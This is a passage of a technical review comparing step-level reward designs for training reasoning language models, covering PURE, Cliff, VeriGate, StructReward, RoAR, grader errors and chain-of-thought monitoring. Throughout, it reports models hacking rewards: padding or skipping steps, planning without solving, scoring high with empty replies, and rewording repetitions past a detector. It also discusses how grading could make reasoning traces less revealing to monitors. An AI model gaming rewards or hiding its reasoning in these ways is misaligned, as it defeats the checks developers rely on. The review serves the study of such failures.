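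So this process reward seems to have encouraged extra steps, the opposite of what Ding and colleagues observed. The length penalty didn't prevent this. For a problem with five reference steps, the penalty applies above 7.5 steps, but a solution with the average excess would have 11.5.

The process-only model also had the lowest share of matching steps, below even the untrained model's, which is odd. If training rewarded that share, it should have gone up. Palandye and colleagues don't specify what "total steps" means in the reward. If it means the steps in the reference, that could explain the result, because extra steps would not lower the reward until the length penalty applied, and each would be another chance to match a reference calculation. If it means the steps the model wrote, leaving out a doubtful calculation would raise the share, and the program could not detect the omission.

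The accuracy gap between process and outcome rewards is too large to come from the choice of test questions, but each reward had only one training run, and another run with a different random seed might produce a smaller gap. The same uncertainty applies to the mixture with 10 percent process reward, which scored 4.5 points below the outcome reward alone. Palandye and colleagues suggest that the two rewards conflicted, but chance is also a plausible explanation.

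The gains over the untrained model are harder to interpret because the team tested that model answering directly, without written reasoning, so part of each gain may come from letting the model write out its work. GSM8K also suits process rewards unusually well because its solutions are mostly short calculations that a program can check. Competition problems often allow several valid approaches, and a program that compares results with one reference solution would reject correct steps from the others.

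With a mixture containing 10 percent outcome reward, 27 of 45 solutions had valid reasoning, compared with 10 under the process-only reward, and accuracy was only 2.6 points lower. A difference this large is unlikely to come from the choice of questions, but it could be specific to these two runs. If repeated runs show the same difference, even a small reward for the final answer may prevent much of the damage from rewarding the share of correct steps.

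## Which other reward designs hold up better?

Researchers have tried several ways to use step-level feedback without encouraging models to skip or pad steps. Some of these designs are meant only to help models learn more from wrong answers, so they don't lower the reward for a flawed positive.

### Valuing a solution by its worst step

*Stop Summation* introduced PURE, which trains a model on step scores from a discriminative PRM. Reinforcement learning usually values a step by adding its reward to the rewards of all later steps. But when developers use a PRM to choose among finished solutions, they often go by the lowest step score, since one bad step can ruin a solution. PURE uses the lowest score in training too. The worst step's score becomes the value of that step and every step before it, and later steps get a value of 0.

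The table shows both rules applied to a nine-step solution from the team's training data. The first three steps plan the solution, and the other six carry it out. Negative scores mark incorrect steps.

| Step | PRM score | Value under the sum | Value under the minimum |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 (planning) | 0.97 | 2.54 | −0.70 |
| 2 (planning) | 0.75 | 1.57 | −0.70 |
| 3 (planning) | 0.99 | 0.82 | −0.70 |
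| 4 | 0.90 | −0.17 | −0.70 |
| 5 | −0.53 | −1.07 | −0.70 |
| 6 | 0.70 | −0.54 | −0.70 |
| 7 | −0.70 | −1.24 | −0.70 |
| 8 | −0.22 | −0.54 | 0 |
| 9 | −0.32 | −0.32 | 0 |

Ignoring the comparison with other rollouts, training with the sum reinforces the planning steps and discourages every step that carries out the plan, including steps 4 and 6, which are correct. A model can then learn to plan without solving the problem. In one response, a model listed seven stages for evaluating a trigonometric expression but calculated nothing. With the minimum, no step of the failed solution in the table gets a positive value. PURE uses a smooth approximation of the minimum, so its values differ slightly from those in the table.

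Taking the minimum also removes the benefit of padding. Adding a planning step with a score of 0.9 would raise the first step's value from 2.54 to 3.44 under the sum, but leave it at −0.70 under the minimum.

Rewarding the minimum step score still lets the model gain by skipping risky work, and the gain is larger than under the sum, unless the PRM gives lower scores when that work is missing. If the model stopped after the three planning steps and their scores didn't change, the minimum would rise from −0.70 to 0.75, while the sum would rise only from 2.54 to 2.71.

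The training runs fit this calculation. With the sum, Qwen2.5-Math-7B collapsed after 25 steps, and by step 80 its average accuracy on five benchmarks was about 30 percent, compared with 39.5 percent before training. With the minimum, training was stable for more than 200 steps. But by about step 270, the model was getting high PRM scores with empty responses or irrelevant ones such as "Thank you." The team saw this in every run that used only PRM rewards.

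Adding an outcome reward for a tenth of the roughly 8,000 training questions prevented this failure. A small outcome reward also seemed to help in Palandye and colleagues' experiment. The table shows average accuracy on the five benchmarks.

| Reward | Qwen2.5-7B (%) | Qwen2.5-Math-7B (%) | Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| No training | 38.6 | 39.5 | 33.5 |
| Outcome only | 43.8 | 48.3 | 40.6 |
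| PRM only, minimum | 45.6 | 49.3 | 40.3 |
| PRM plus outcomes for a tenth of questions | 47.6 | 53.3 | 43.3 |

The mixed reward did best with all three models. For Qwen2.5-Math-7B, most of its five-point lead over the outcome reward comes from the 2023 American Mathematics Competitions set, which has only 40 questions. On the other four benchmarks, the average lead is 0.6 points. For Qwen2.5-7B, the lead is spread more evenly across the benchmarks. The scores come from the best saved version of each model, so they don't reflect any collapse later in training.

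The mixed reward wasn't completely stable either. When the team doubled the weight of the process rewards, Qwen2.5-7B started writing long, repetitive solutions that still ended in the right answer, and training collapsed within five updates. Scoring the repetitive solutions as wrong didn't help much, because the model learned to repeat itself in different words, which the repetition detector missed.

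PURE should lower the reward for a flawed positive whenever the PRM gives the invalid step a low score. *Stop Summation* didn't measure how often this happens. Its PRM had an F1 of 57.5 on ProcessBench, compared with 83.3 for FAPO's grader, so the PRM probably misses many flaws.

### Sparing the steps before a mistake

*Cliff* addresses a different weakness of outcome rewards, which penalize the correct opening of a wrong solution as heavily as the mistake itself. A stronger model, the teacher, first solves the question. If the answer checker accepts the teacher's answer, the teacher compares each rollout with its own solution and looks for the first mistake in the incorrect ones. If the teacher's answer is wrong, *Cliff* uses ordinary GRPO for that question.

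Let A₊ and A₋ be the usual GRPO advantages for correct and incorrect rollouts. Cliff assigns advantages to tokens as follows:

- All tokens in a correct rollout get A₊ − b.
- Tokens before the first mistake in an incorrect rollout get kA₊ − b.
- Tokens from the first mistake onward get A₋ − b.

Here k sets the bonus for a correct opening, and b makes the advantages average to zero over all tokens in the group.

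Suppose three of eight rollouts are correct, all eight have the same length, and each incorrect rollout goes wrong halfway through. The table shows the advantages under each method.

| Part of the group | GRPO | Cliff, k = 0 | Cliff, k = 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correct rollouts | +1.29 | +1.05 | +0.65 |
| Incorrect rollouts, before the mistake | −0.77 | −0.24 | +0.65 |
| Incorrect rollouts, from the mistake onward | −0.77 | −1.02 | −1.42 |

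With k = 0, the correct opening loses much less than under GRPO. With k = 1, it earns as much per token as a correct solution, so a model could increase its reward by writing a long opening and delaying the difficult part.

*Cliff* derives two conditions that together rule out this kind of length hacking:

- A correct rollout must have a higher total advantage, summed over its tokens, than any incorrect one. It is enough for k to be smaller than the average length of correct rollouts divided by the maximum allowed length, which was about 0.3 in the team's training.
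- An incorrect rollout must not gain from a longer correct opening. This requires kA₊ to be no larger than b. In training b was about 0.05, so k would have to be very small.

The team therefore set k to 0. Each extra token in a correct opening then gets −b, a small penalty if b is positive. Cliff also treats a rollout that reaches the length limit as wrong from its first token. Otherwise, a model could get credit for a long solution that made no mistake only because it never finished.

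The experiments partly support this choice. With Qwen3-4B as the student, average accuracy on mathematics was 65.7 percent for k = 0, 64.7 percent for k = 0.5 and 64.0 percent for k = 1, compared with 61.7 percent for GRPO. Responses averaged about 1,500 tokens at k = 0 and nearly 2,000 at k = 1, but those at k = 0.5 were no longer than those at k = 0. Since 0.5 is well above both limits, the conditions seem stricter than necessary.

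*Cliff* reports that its method improves on GRPO by 7 percent in relative terms, or about 2 percentage points on average across 12 combinations of two small students, three teachers and two subjects, mathematics and programming. When the teacher only judged whole solutions, the gain over GRPO was about 0.7 points, so most of the benefit seems to come from locating the mistake.

### How much the teacher depends on its reference

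The team tested possible teachers on 100 solutions to DAPO-Math problems, half of them right and half wrong. The table shows how often each teacher's verdict agreed with the answer checker's.

| Teacher | With a correct reference (%) | With its own solution (%) | With an incorrect reference (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-32B | 91 | 88 | 60 |
| Gemma3-27B | 93 | 86 | 51 |
| Unnamed frontier model | 92 | 91 | 81 |

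With an incorrect reference, Gemma3-27B did about as well as random guessing. This is why Cliff uses only teacher solutions that the answer checker accepts. With Qwen3-32B as the teacher, removing that requirement lowered the Qwen3-4B student's average accuracy in mathematics from 64.6 to 62.7 percent, which was still higher than GRPO's.

Locating the mistake is harder than judging the whole solution. Even with a correct reference, Qwen3-32B placed the mistake within one sentence of the human annotators' choice only 57 percent of the time. In one case, the teacher rejected a true statement about a repeating sequence because the statement wasn't enough to solve the problem. The annotator placed the first mistake 20 sentences later.

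### Does Cliff penalize flawed positives?

Cliff's formula gives full credit to every rollout that counts as correct. If the answer checker decides which rollouts count, flawed positives get full credit too.

*Cliff* doesn't make clear whether the teacher's verdict can override the checker's, but several details suggest that it can. To save computation, *Cliff* doesn't use the teacher when the checker marks the rollouts in a group all right or all wrong. The appendix says this loses signal when the teacher would have disagreed with the checker, which would be true only if the teacher's verdict affected the reward.

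The appendix also includes a flawed positive that the teacher rejected. The student had to count the three-digit numbers with an odd number of even digits. It used 125, 100, 100 and 125 for the four cases instead of 100, 125, 125 and 100, but still reached the correct total of 450.

Even if the teacher's verdict counts, Cliff probably penalizes few flawed positives. The prompt tells the teacher that a solution with the right answer is "almost always correct" and instructs it to accept doubtful steps and ignore failed attempts that the student later corrects. The teacher also never reads groups in which every answer is right, so Cliff can't penalize flawed positives in those groups.

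### Step scores that depend on the final answer

Two other designs use the final answer as a gate that determines when step scores affect training. In *VeriGate*, the gate depends on the whole group:

- If at least one answer is right, the model trains with ordinary GRPO.
- If all the answers are wrong, a PRM scores the steps. Each step's value is the sum of its own score and the scores of all later steps, and VeriGate normalizes these values across the group.

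The gate keeps the PRM score from overriding the answer checker. It also gives the model something to learn from on hard questions. Before training, all the rollouts in Qwen2.5-1.5B-Instruct's group were wrong for 46 percent of the MATH questions.

*VeriGate* reports average relative gains in accuracy of about 20 percent for the 1.5-billion-parameter model and 12 percent for a 7-billion-parameter one, which correspond to about 3.0 and 1.6 percentage points. The table shows the smaller model's average accuracy on six benchmarks.

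| Reward | Average accuracy (%) |
|---|---|
| Outcome reward, GRPO | 24.8 |
| One PRM score for the whole solution | 10.0 |
| The same score, used only when every answer is wrong | 26.7 |
| VeriGate's step values without the gate | 21.7 |
| VeriGate | 27.8 |

The gate seems to matter more than how the PRM scores are combined. It added 16.7 points to the version with one score per solution and 6.1 points to the version with step values. But Dr. GRPO, a GRPO variant and the best outcome-only method, averaged 26.6 percent, only about 1.2 points below VeriGate.

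A separate test on hard questions shows how much a model can exploit the PRM that trains it. A model trained only on one PRM's scores averaged 0.51 under that PRM but 0.03 under a different one. VeriGate's model averaged 0.20 under its training PRM and 0.14 under the other, so its improvement was less specific to the PRM that trained it.

Padding can still raise a solution's values when every answer is wrong. Suppose the PRM gives every step a score of 0.5. The first step is worth 5 in a ten-step solution but 2.5 in a five-step one, so training favors the opening of the longer solution. *VeriGate* proves that raising or rescaling all the values in a group by the same amount has no effect. This doesn't rule out padding, which changes one solution's values relative to the others. The gate limits the problem because step scores count only when no rollout in the group gets the right answer.

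VeriGate doesn't penalize flawed positives. It uses the PRM only in groups without a single right answer, and those groups can't contain any.

In *StructReward*, Li, Sun and Zhao (2026) reversed the condition by counting steps only when the final answer is right. They trained Qwen3-VL models on problems that combine text and images, each with a reference solution whose steps had already been checked. The model writes a short result for each step, and a program, rather than a grader, calculates the share of these results that match the reference in the same order.

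A solution earns 0.10 for the correct format and another 0.25 for the right answer. If the answer is right, it also earns up to 0.75, depending on the share of matching steps. This step reward is 15 percent higher if the final step's result agrees with the reported answer. The table gives four examples, assuming that the reference has a step that states the final answer.

| Solution | Reward |
|---|---|
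| Right answer, all four steps match | 1.21 |
| Right answer, only the last of four steps matches | 0.57 |
| Right answer, stated in a single step | 1.21 |
| Wrong answer, three of four steps match | 0.10 |

The gate prevents a model from offsetting a wrong answer with correct steps, which it could do if a step-ratio reward replaced the outcome reward. Flawed positives with invented intermediate results lose about half of the maximum reward, and padding lowers the reward because the extra steps don't match anything.

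But a model can earn the maximum under this formula by skipping the reasoning and writing one step that contains only the answer. Li and colleagues first trained the models to imitate solutions with 3 to 12 steps, and the reinforcement learning was short, with 1,000 groups of eight rollouts. Both make it less likely that the models discovered this shortcut, but longer training might lead them to it. Li and colleagues acknowledge that sound solutions can also lose reward if they take a different route from the reference.

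Accuracy rose by an average of 4.0 percentage points over the original models, across sizes of 2, 4 and 8 billion parameters. But the training included imitation and error-detection exercises as well as the step reward. Without a run that used only an outcome reward, we can't tell how much the step reward contributed. Li and colleagues also didn't measure how often right answers had flawed reasoning.

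### Rewarding agreement between rollouts

Another approach uses neither a grader nor a reference solution. In *Improving Reasoning with Rollout Agreement for Group-Based Policy Optimization*, Son, Hong and colleagues (2026) suspected that when several rollouts reach the same right answer, the one whose reasoning is least like the others is more likely to be flawed.

They tested this on a GRPO-trained model with 1.5 billion parameters. For each of 126 problems, annotators read the solutions with the highest and lowest agreement among those that reached the right answer, without knowing which was which. The annotators found unresolved errors or insufficient support for the answer in 35 percent of the low-agreement solutions and 22 percent of the high-agreement ones. The biggest difference was in internal contradictions.

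Their method, RoAR, compares the reasoning in each rollout with that in every other rollout in the group, including those with wrong answers. The similarity score averages two measures, one of how close the texts are in meaning, based on numerical representations of them, and one of how many words they share. Only rollouts with the right answer get a bonus, equal to their average similarity to the others. Unlike the double rollouts of Qian and colleagues, RoAR requires no extra sampling, and training took almost the same time as ordinary GRPO.

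After training, annotators read solutions to 100 problems that four models had all answered correctly. They didn't know which model had written each solution.

| Training method | Valid, or with errors the model corrected (%) | Flawed (%) |
|---|---|---|
| GRPO | 68 | 32 |
| GRPO-CARE, which rewards answers that follow from the reasoning | 73 | 27 |
| DRA-GRPO, which favors diverse solutions | 63 | 37 |
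| RoAR | 82 | 18 |

This is some of the more direct evidence that a change in reward can reduce flawed positives. If RoAR and GRPO had the same rate of flaws, a gap of 14 points would occur only about one time in 50. RoAR also had the lowest rate when GPT-6.1 Sol labeled the same solutions, and 79 percent of those labels matched the human ones. But the audit covers only problems that all four models could solve, so it is little evidence about harder ones.

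The audit also compares only one trained model per method. In Son and colleagues' main comparison, average accuracy was 55.5 percent for RoAR and 49.5 percent for GRPO. When they averaged three training runs per method, the gap shrank from 6.0 to 1.7 points, and it was 1.4 points for a 4-billion-parameter model. These smaller gaps are about the same size as the variation between runs. The gap in reasoning might also shrink, but finding out would require auditing the other runs.

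RoAR can also favor flawed solutions when many rollouts share the same flaw. Suppose five of eight rollouts reach the right answer through the same shortcut, one reaches it through sound reasoning, and two are wrong. If the similarity is 0.8 between any two shortcuts and 0.5 between every other pair, each shortcut gets a bonus of 0.67 and the sound solution gets 0.50. With 1 point for a right answer, the advantages are +0.62 for each shortcut and +0.38 for the sound solution.

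The bonus also doesn't require the reasoning to have any content. Yu and colleagues' puzzle model, which replaced its reasoning with the same three placeholder words every time, would have earned the maximum bonus on every right answer. More generally, a rollout scores higher if it leaves out the same step or includes the same filler as most other rollouts.

### How the designs compare

Of these designs, only PURE and StructReward directly lower the reward for right answers with bad steps, and under both a model can still gain by leaving steps out. The table is based on the reward rules because most of the studies didn't count flawed positives or skipped steps.

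| Design | Does it penalize flawed positives? | Can skipping or padding raise the reward? |
|---|---|---|
| PURE | Yes, if the PRM gives the invalid step a low score | Skipping can if the PRM misses the gap; padding generally can't |
| Cliff, k = 0 | Rarely, and only if the teacher's verdict overrides the answer checker's | Padding can't while b is positive; skipping has little benefit |
| VeriGate | No | Padding can when every answer in the group is wrong |
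| StructReward | Yes, if the steps don't match the reference | Skipping can; padding can't |
| RoAR | Only if the flawed reasoning is unusual for the group | Both can if other rollouts do the same |

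## What can go wrong when a model grades reasoning during training?

PURE, Cliff and VeriGate, like FAPO, rely on a model to judge reasoning. A grader that does well on a benchmark can still cause problems in training, where it grades many solutions to the same question, written by a model that changes in response to the grades.

### Right verdicts for the wrong reasons

Graders can produce flawed positives of their own when a poor critique ends in the right verdict.

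Wang, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Outcome Accuracy is Not Enough*, studied this in judges, which are models that choose the better of two responses. Another team had already found flawed critiques behind many correct choices on this task. Wang and Liu's team used HelpSteer3, a dataset in which experts compared responses and explained their preferences. GPT-5 split each explanation into separate reasons, and a second model counted how many of these appeared among the five reasons the judge had given. Each of the judge's reasons could match only one human reason, so a vague one couldn't count several times. A judge's rationale consistency is the average share of human reasons it recovers.

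The best of the 19 models tested recovered only about 40 percent of the human reasons. OpenAI's o3 and o3-mini chose the better response about equally often, but o3-mini's rationale consistency was almost 50 percent lower. In one example, a user wanted short advertisements with a limit of 100. Both models chose the right response, but o3-mini chose it partly because of the words "Under 100 Characters" in its heading, while o3 compared the actual lengths and found that the other response left out the product's name.

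The team then trained Qwen3 models with 14 and 30 billion parameters as judges, using GRPO. They rewarded one version only for the right choice. For the other, they multiplied that reward by a score for the judge's reasons, so a wrong choice still earned nothing. The score was higher when the reasons that matched the experts' came early in the judge's list. Suppose the experts gave four reasons and the judge lists three. If the first and third match, the score is (1/1 + 2/3) / 4 = 0.42. If the second and third match instead, it is (1/2 + 2/3) / 4 = 0.29.

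| Measure | Before training | Reward for the choice only | Reward for choice and reasons |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rationale consistency, HelpSteer3 | 0.25 | 0.21 | 0.37 |
| Rationale consistency, creative writing | 0.24 | 0.17 | 0.25 |
| Reasons that praise one response without comparing it to the other (%) | 17.8 | 62.0 | 0.05 |

Training judges on choices alone made their reasons worse, although they learned to choose about as well on the training data as judges trained with the combined reward. On two other benchmarks, the combined-reward judges were more accurate, by an average of 6.1 points for the smaller model and 4.3 for the larger. Rewarding the reasons alone also failed, because the model then made choices that contradicted its reasons.

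Wang and colleagues use "deceptive alignment" to describe judges that make the right choice for the wrong reasons, but the term usually refers to models that conceal their goals. Their results show that the judges rely on shortcuts, not that they conceal their goals. Low consistency with the experts' reasons also doesn't prove that a judge's reasons are false, since the judge may have detected something the experts didn't mention.

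Mathematical errors are less a matter of preference, and FAPO's grader has to identify the step where the error occurs, both in training and on ProcessBench. But neither its training reward nor its benchmark score depends on whether the explanation in its critique is correct. A grader can pick the right step for a bad reason, and may misjudge the next solution if it applies the same reasoning there.

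*DeepSeekMath-V2* (Shao, Luo and colleagues, 2025) trained one model to write mathematical proofs and another, the verifier, to grade them. The verifier lists the problems it finds and gives the proof 1 point if it is complete and rigorous, 0.5 if it has minor errors or omissions, and 0 if it is fundamentally flawed. At first, the verifier's reward depended mainly on how close its score was to an expert's. If the expert had given 0.5, the verifier could earn the full reward by giving 0.5 and describing a gap that didn't exist. The most direct remedy is to grade the verifier's critiques too.

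The team therefore had experts rate the verifier's critiques and trained a meta-verifier to predict those ratings. They multiplied the verifier's reward by the meta-verifier's rating, so a critique rated 0 gets no reward even if the proof's score is right. This raised the average critique rating from 0.85 to 0.96, while the proof scores stayed equally accurate. But these ratings came from the meta-verifier, and the verifier had been trained to get high ratings from it. Some of the gain may therefore come from learning what the meta-verifier rates highly, and only new expert ratings could rule that out.

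A meta-verifier can also make mistakes, but its task is easier because it only has to check whether a reported problem is real, while the verifier has to find the problem.

StepFun's *Step 3.5 Flash* (2026) describes a similar check used to train a 196-billion-parameter model. For tasks without a verifiable answer, a GenRM compares each response with a fixed reference response. While the GenRM is being trained, another model, MetaRM, lowers the GenRM's reward if it reaches the right preference through flawed logic. In a 200-step test on an internal model, adding MetaRM improved every benchmark by 0.5 to 3 percent. This suggests that checking critiques is practical for large models, but the gain is modest and doesn't show how much the critiques improved.

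### Errors that rollouts share

Grading errors do little harm if they are random. On its benchmark, FAPO-GenRM-4B accepts an estimated 94.2 percent of sound solutions and 8.6 percent of flawed ones. With FAPO's default penalty, an accepted right answer earns 1 and a flagged one earns 0, so sound solutions earn 0.942 on average and flawed ones 0.086. The difference is 0.856, compared with 1 for a perfect grader, so learning is slightly slower but training still favours sound reasoning.

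*Checking the Checkers* (Gupta and Joshi, 2026), a review of 58 studies, describes the same effect for checkers of final answers. Random errors multiply the difference in reward between right and wrong answers by J, which is 1 minus the rate of wrong acceptances minus the rate of wrong rejections. As long as J is positive, the average update points in the right direction.

This argument fails if the grader's errors depend on something the rollouts share. Suppose all eight rollouts for a question are sound, but five use a standard method and three use an unusual one. The table shows the advantages when the grader wrongly flags sound reasoning and flagged answers earn 0.

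| Solutions that the grader wrongly flags | Advantage, standard method | Advantage, unusual method |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 0 |
| Three at random | 0 on average | 0 on average |
| The three that use the unusual method | +0.77 | −1.29 |
| All eight | 0 | 0 |

Random false alarms affect both methods equally and cancel out over many groups. But if the grader always rejects the unusual method, every update makes that method less likely, and sampling more solutions doesn't help. Missed flaws can cause the opposite bias, because a shortcut that the grader always accepts gets the same reward as sound reasoning. An error that affects all eight solutions causes no bias, but the group contributes nothing to training.

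In the studies that Gupta and Joshi reviewed, the kind of error mattered more than how often it occurred. In one, reversing the rewards on 40 percent of the questions lowered Qwen2.5-7B's final accuracy on MATH-500 only from 75.9 to 72.0 percent. In controlled arithmetic experiments by Egashira and colleagues, a checker that accepted wrong answers with one particular feature reduced accuracy from 85.6 to 0.6 percent, because the model learned to produce that feature. When the checker made another error of this kind only half the time, the model didn't learn to exploit it.

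Xin (2026), in *Are Verifier Errors Independent Within a GRPO Group?*, estimated how strongly errors cluster. The study sampled 24,998 groups of eight answers from Qwen2.5-1.5B and scored them with rule-based answer checkers. The correlation between the errors in a group was 0.53. By a standard formula from survey statistics, eight answers then provide as much information about the checker's errors as

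8 / (1 + 7 × 0.53) = 1.7

independent answers. Errors clustered strongly for answers that contained fractions, roots or algebraic expressions, and hardly at all for those with units or percent signs.

The correlation doesn't prove that the errors bias training, as Xin recognizes, because it could arise just from some questions being harder to check than others. Suppose a checker never errs on nine questions out of ten and errs 60 percent of the time on the tenth, independently for each answer. The correlation across all groups is then 0.57, even though the errors within each group are random. Gupta and Joshi express the same reservation about Xin's result. Xin also doesn't explain in the method section how the checker's errors were distinguished from wrong answers in the many rollouts that no person had labelled.

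When Xin recalculated the advantages with four versions of the checker, at most 0.83 percent of groups contained an answer whose advantage changed sign. This suggests that the choice between those versions matters little, but the comparison can't detect errors that all four make. The study didn't train a model, so it doesn't show how the correlation affects learning.

Both papers mainly concern checkers of final answers, so applying their results to graders of reasoning is an inference, though it seems a reasonable one. The model's solutions to a question often follow the same approach, so a grader that misunderstands a theorem will probably misjudge every solution that uses it. Using several critiques of each solution would average out only the grader's random errors.

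Adding other graders helps less than one might hope. One study in the review found that nine leading models used as judges gave only about as much information as two independent votes, because they made the same mistakes.

A better reply is to look for clusters of errors before training and fix their causes. *When the Reward Suite Is Leaky* did this for programs. It used 16 samples per task to estimate which tasks would reward wrong code, and repairing the 18 worst sets of tests removed about half of the problem. To do the same for a model that grades reasoning, developers could take a sample of questions and have people check the grader's verdicts on several solutions to each. If the grader repeatedly makes the same mistake on a question, they could give it a worked solution or drop the question. But this would find only the errors the grader makes on solutions written by the model before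 training.

### When the model changes and the grader doesn't

A fixed grader can become less accurate as training proceeds, because the model's remaining mistakes may become harder to spot and the model may learn to write reasoning that scores highly even when it is wrong.

Gupta and Joshi cite evidence for the first. In one study, a verifier with no reference answer rejected 68 percent of a weak model's wrong responses but only 17 percent of a strong model's. That comparison didn't involve reinforcement learning, but another study they cite found that a fixed process reward model lost accuracy while a model trained against it.

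Tiwari, Tomar and colleagues (2026), in *Reward Under Attack*, tested the second possibility on three open PRMs from two families. Changes in wording barely affected the scores, so the PRMs weren't simply responding to style. But the scores often didn't fall when the team introduced logical errors, and the two families missed different kinds of error.

The team then trained Qwen2.5-1.5B-Instruct on problems from the 2024 AIME, using only PRM scores as the reward. The scores rose above 0.9 out of 1, but fewer than 4 percent of the answers were right. About 43 percent of the rise came from style. One PRM encouraged elaborate but flawed reasoning, and the other encouraged short responses that avoided errors by containing little substance. The second PRM had withstood the team's direct attempts to inflate its scores, but that didn't protect it in training.

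These conditions were unusually favourable to reward hacking. A model with 1.5 billion parameters can solve very few AIME problems, so it had little chance of raising its reward by solving them, and no answer checker limited the reward it could get in other ways. FAPO prevents this kind of collapse by always giving a wrong answer −1. The experiment is therefore strong evidence against using these PRM scores as the only reward, but weak evidence that FAPO's grader would fail in the same way. Among right answers, though, FAPO relies entirely on its grader, so a model could still learn which flaws the grader misses.

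The usual PRM tests measure how well a PRM locates errors or ranks sound solutions above flawed ones. *Quality-Diversity Stress Tests for Process Reward Models* (2026) points out that these tests don't directly examine how a PRM holds up under this kind of pressure.

One remedy is to train the grader on mistakes designed to be hard to detect. *Adversarial Training for Process Reward Models* (2025) rewards a generator for turning correct steps into incorrect ones that the process reward model (PRM) marks as correct, and rewards the PRM for classifying steps correctly. As the PRM improves, the generator has to produce subtler errors. But a generator that alters single steps may never produce the kinds of flaws that a model develops while solving whole problems, such as leaving out a difficult calculation.

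Shao and colleagues instead retrained their verifier on the latest proofs from the model it was grading. To label a new proof, the verifier writes many critiques of it, and the meta-verifier checks each reported problem. If enough of the harshest critiques hold up, the proof gets the score they gave it. If none of the reported problems is real, it gets full marks. The team discards the remaining proofs or sends them to experts. In the last two rounds, this procedure replaced human labelling entirely, and the team reports that the labels agreed well with expert judgement in spot checks.

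The resulting model solved five of the six problems from the 2025 International Mathematical Olympiad and scored 118 out of 120 on the 2024 Putnam, a competition for undergraduates. Experts assessed the proofs, so the model hadn't merely learned to satisfy its verifier. The scores also depended on an extensive search, in which the model wrote and revised many proofs for each problem and the verifier checked each proof for errors up to 64 times. No model was trained with a fixed verifier for comparison, so the experiment can't show how much retraining the verifier contributed.

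The result also qualifies DeepSeek's earlier view that model-based process rewards inevitably lead to reward hacking. Ten months after the R1 report, DeepSeek used a language model's grades as the main reward for writing proofs, and the proofs got better by human standards. Retraining the grading model may be part of the explanation, although DeepSeek had originally objected to such rewards partly because retraining takes extra resources.

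Automatic labelling still can't catch a flaw that the verifier is unable to recognize. If each critique has a 5 percent chance of finding a certain flaw, and the critiques are independent, all 64 will miss it about 4 percent of the time. If the chance is zero, every critique will miss it and the proof will enter the training data with full marks. Experts could check for such flaws by labelling a small random sample of proofs in each round, including some that passed.

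### Grading reasoning and monitoring it

Developers also read a model's reasoning to check whether the model is cheating on a task or planning something its users wouldn't want. OpenAI's *Evaluating chain-of-thought monitorability* says this could be far more effective than monitoring only actions and outputs. It also notes a widespread worry that changes in training could make the reasoning less informative.

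Grading can teach a model to leave out doubtful steps, which makes the trace look sounder but reveal less. It is useful to a reader when a model says that it guessed an answer, but a grader that penalizes guessing gives the model an incentive to write a plausible derivation instead.

Redwood Research's *A review of “Investigating the consequences of accidentally grading CoT during RL”* describes a case, which OpenAI treats as an accident, in which automated graders saw the chain of thought during reinforcement learning. OpenAI therefore evidently intends to keep the chain of thought from these graders. That practice conflicts with grading the full trace, as FAPO does when a model writes its reasoning and answer as one text.

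The accident affected some of the training of recent OpenAI models. OpenAI presented evidence that the accident hadn't made the models' reasoning harder to monitor, and Redwood Research, an AI safety organization, mostly agreed with the analysis. This suggests that some exposure to graders doesn't necessarily make a chain of thought harder to monitor. The accident provides weaker evidence about methods like FAPO, which deliberately reward a model for reasoning that a grader approves of.

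Many reasoning models think at length before writing up their answer, so a possible compromise is to grade only the written solution. *DeepSeekMath-V2*, for example, bases the reward on the proof and on the model's written assessment of it. *Step 3.5 Flash* instructs its grader to check the steps in science and mathematics answers, and counts a right answer with a faulty step as wrong.

This would also settle the dispute over withdrawn errors. A model could make a mistake and correct it while thinking without losing any reward, as long as its final written solution is valid.

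Grading only the solution isn't possible for models that don't separate it from their thinking, such as Qwen2.5-32B in the main FAPO experiment. When a model does separate them, the same network still writes both parts, so habits it learns for the solution could spread to the thinking. A valid solution also doesn't show how the model found the answer, because the model could have recalled it and then constructed a proof that satisfies the grader. That may not matter to a user who needs a sound proof, but for a developer who wants to know how the model works, training would at least put less pressure on the model to hide the recall in its ungraded thinking.
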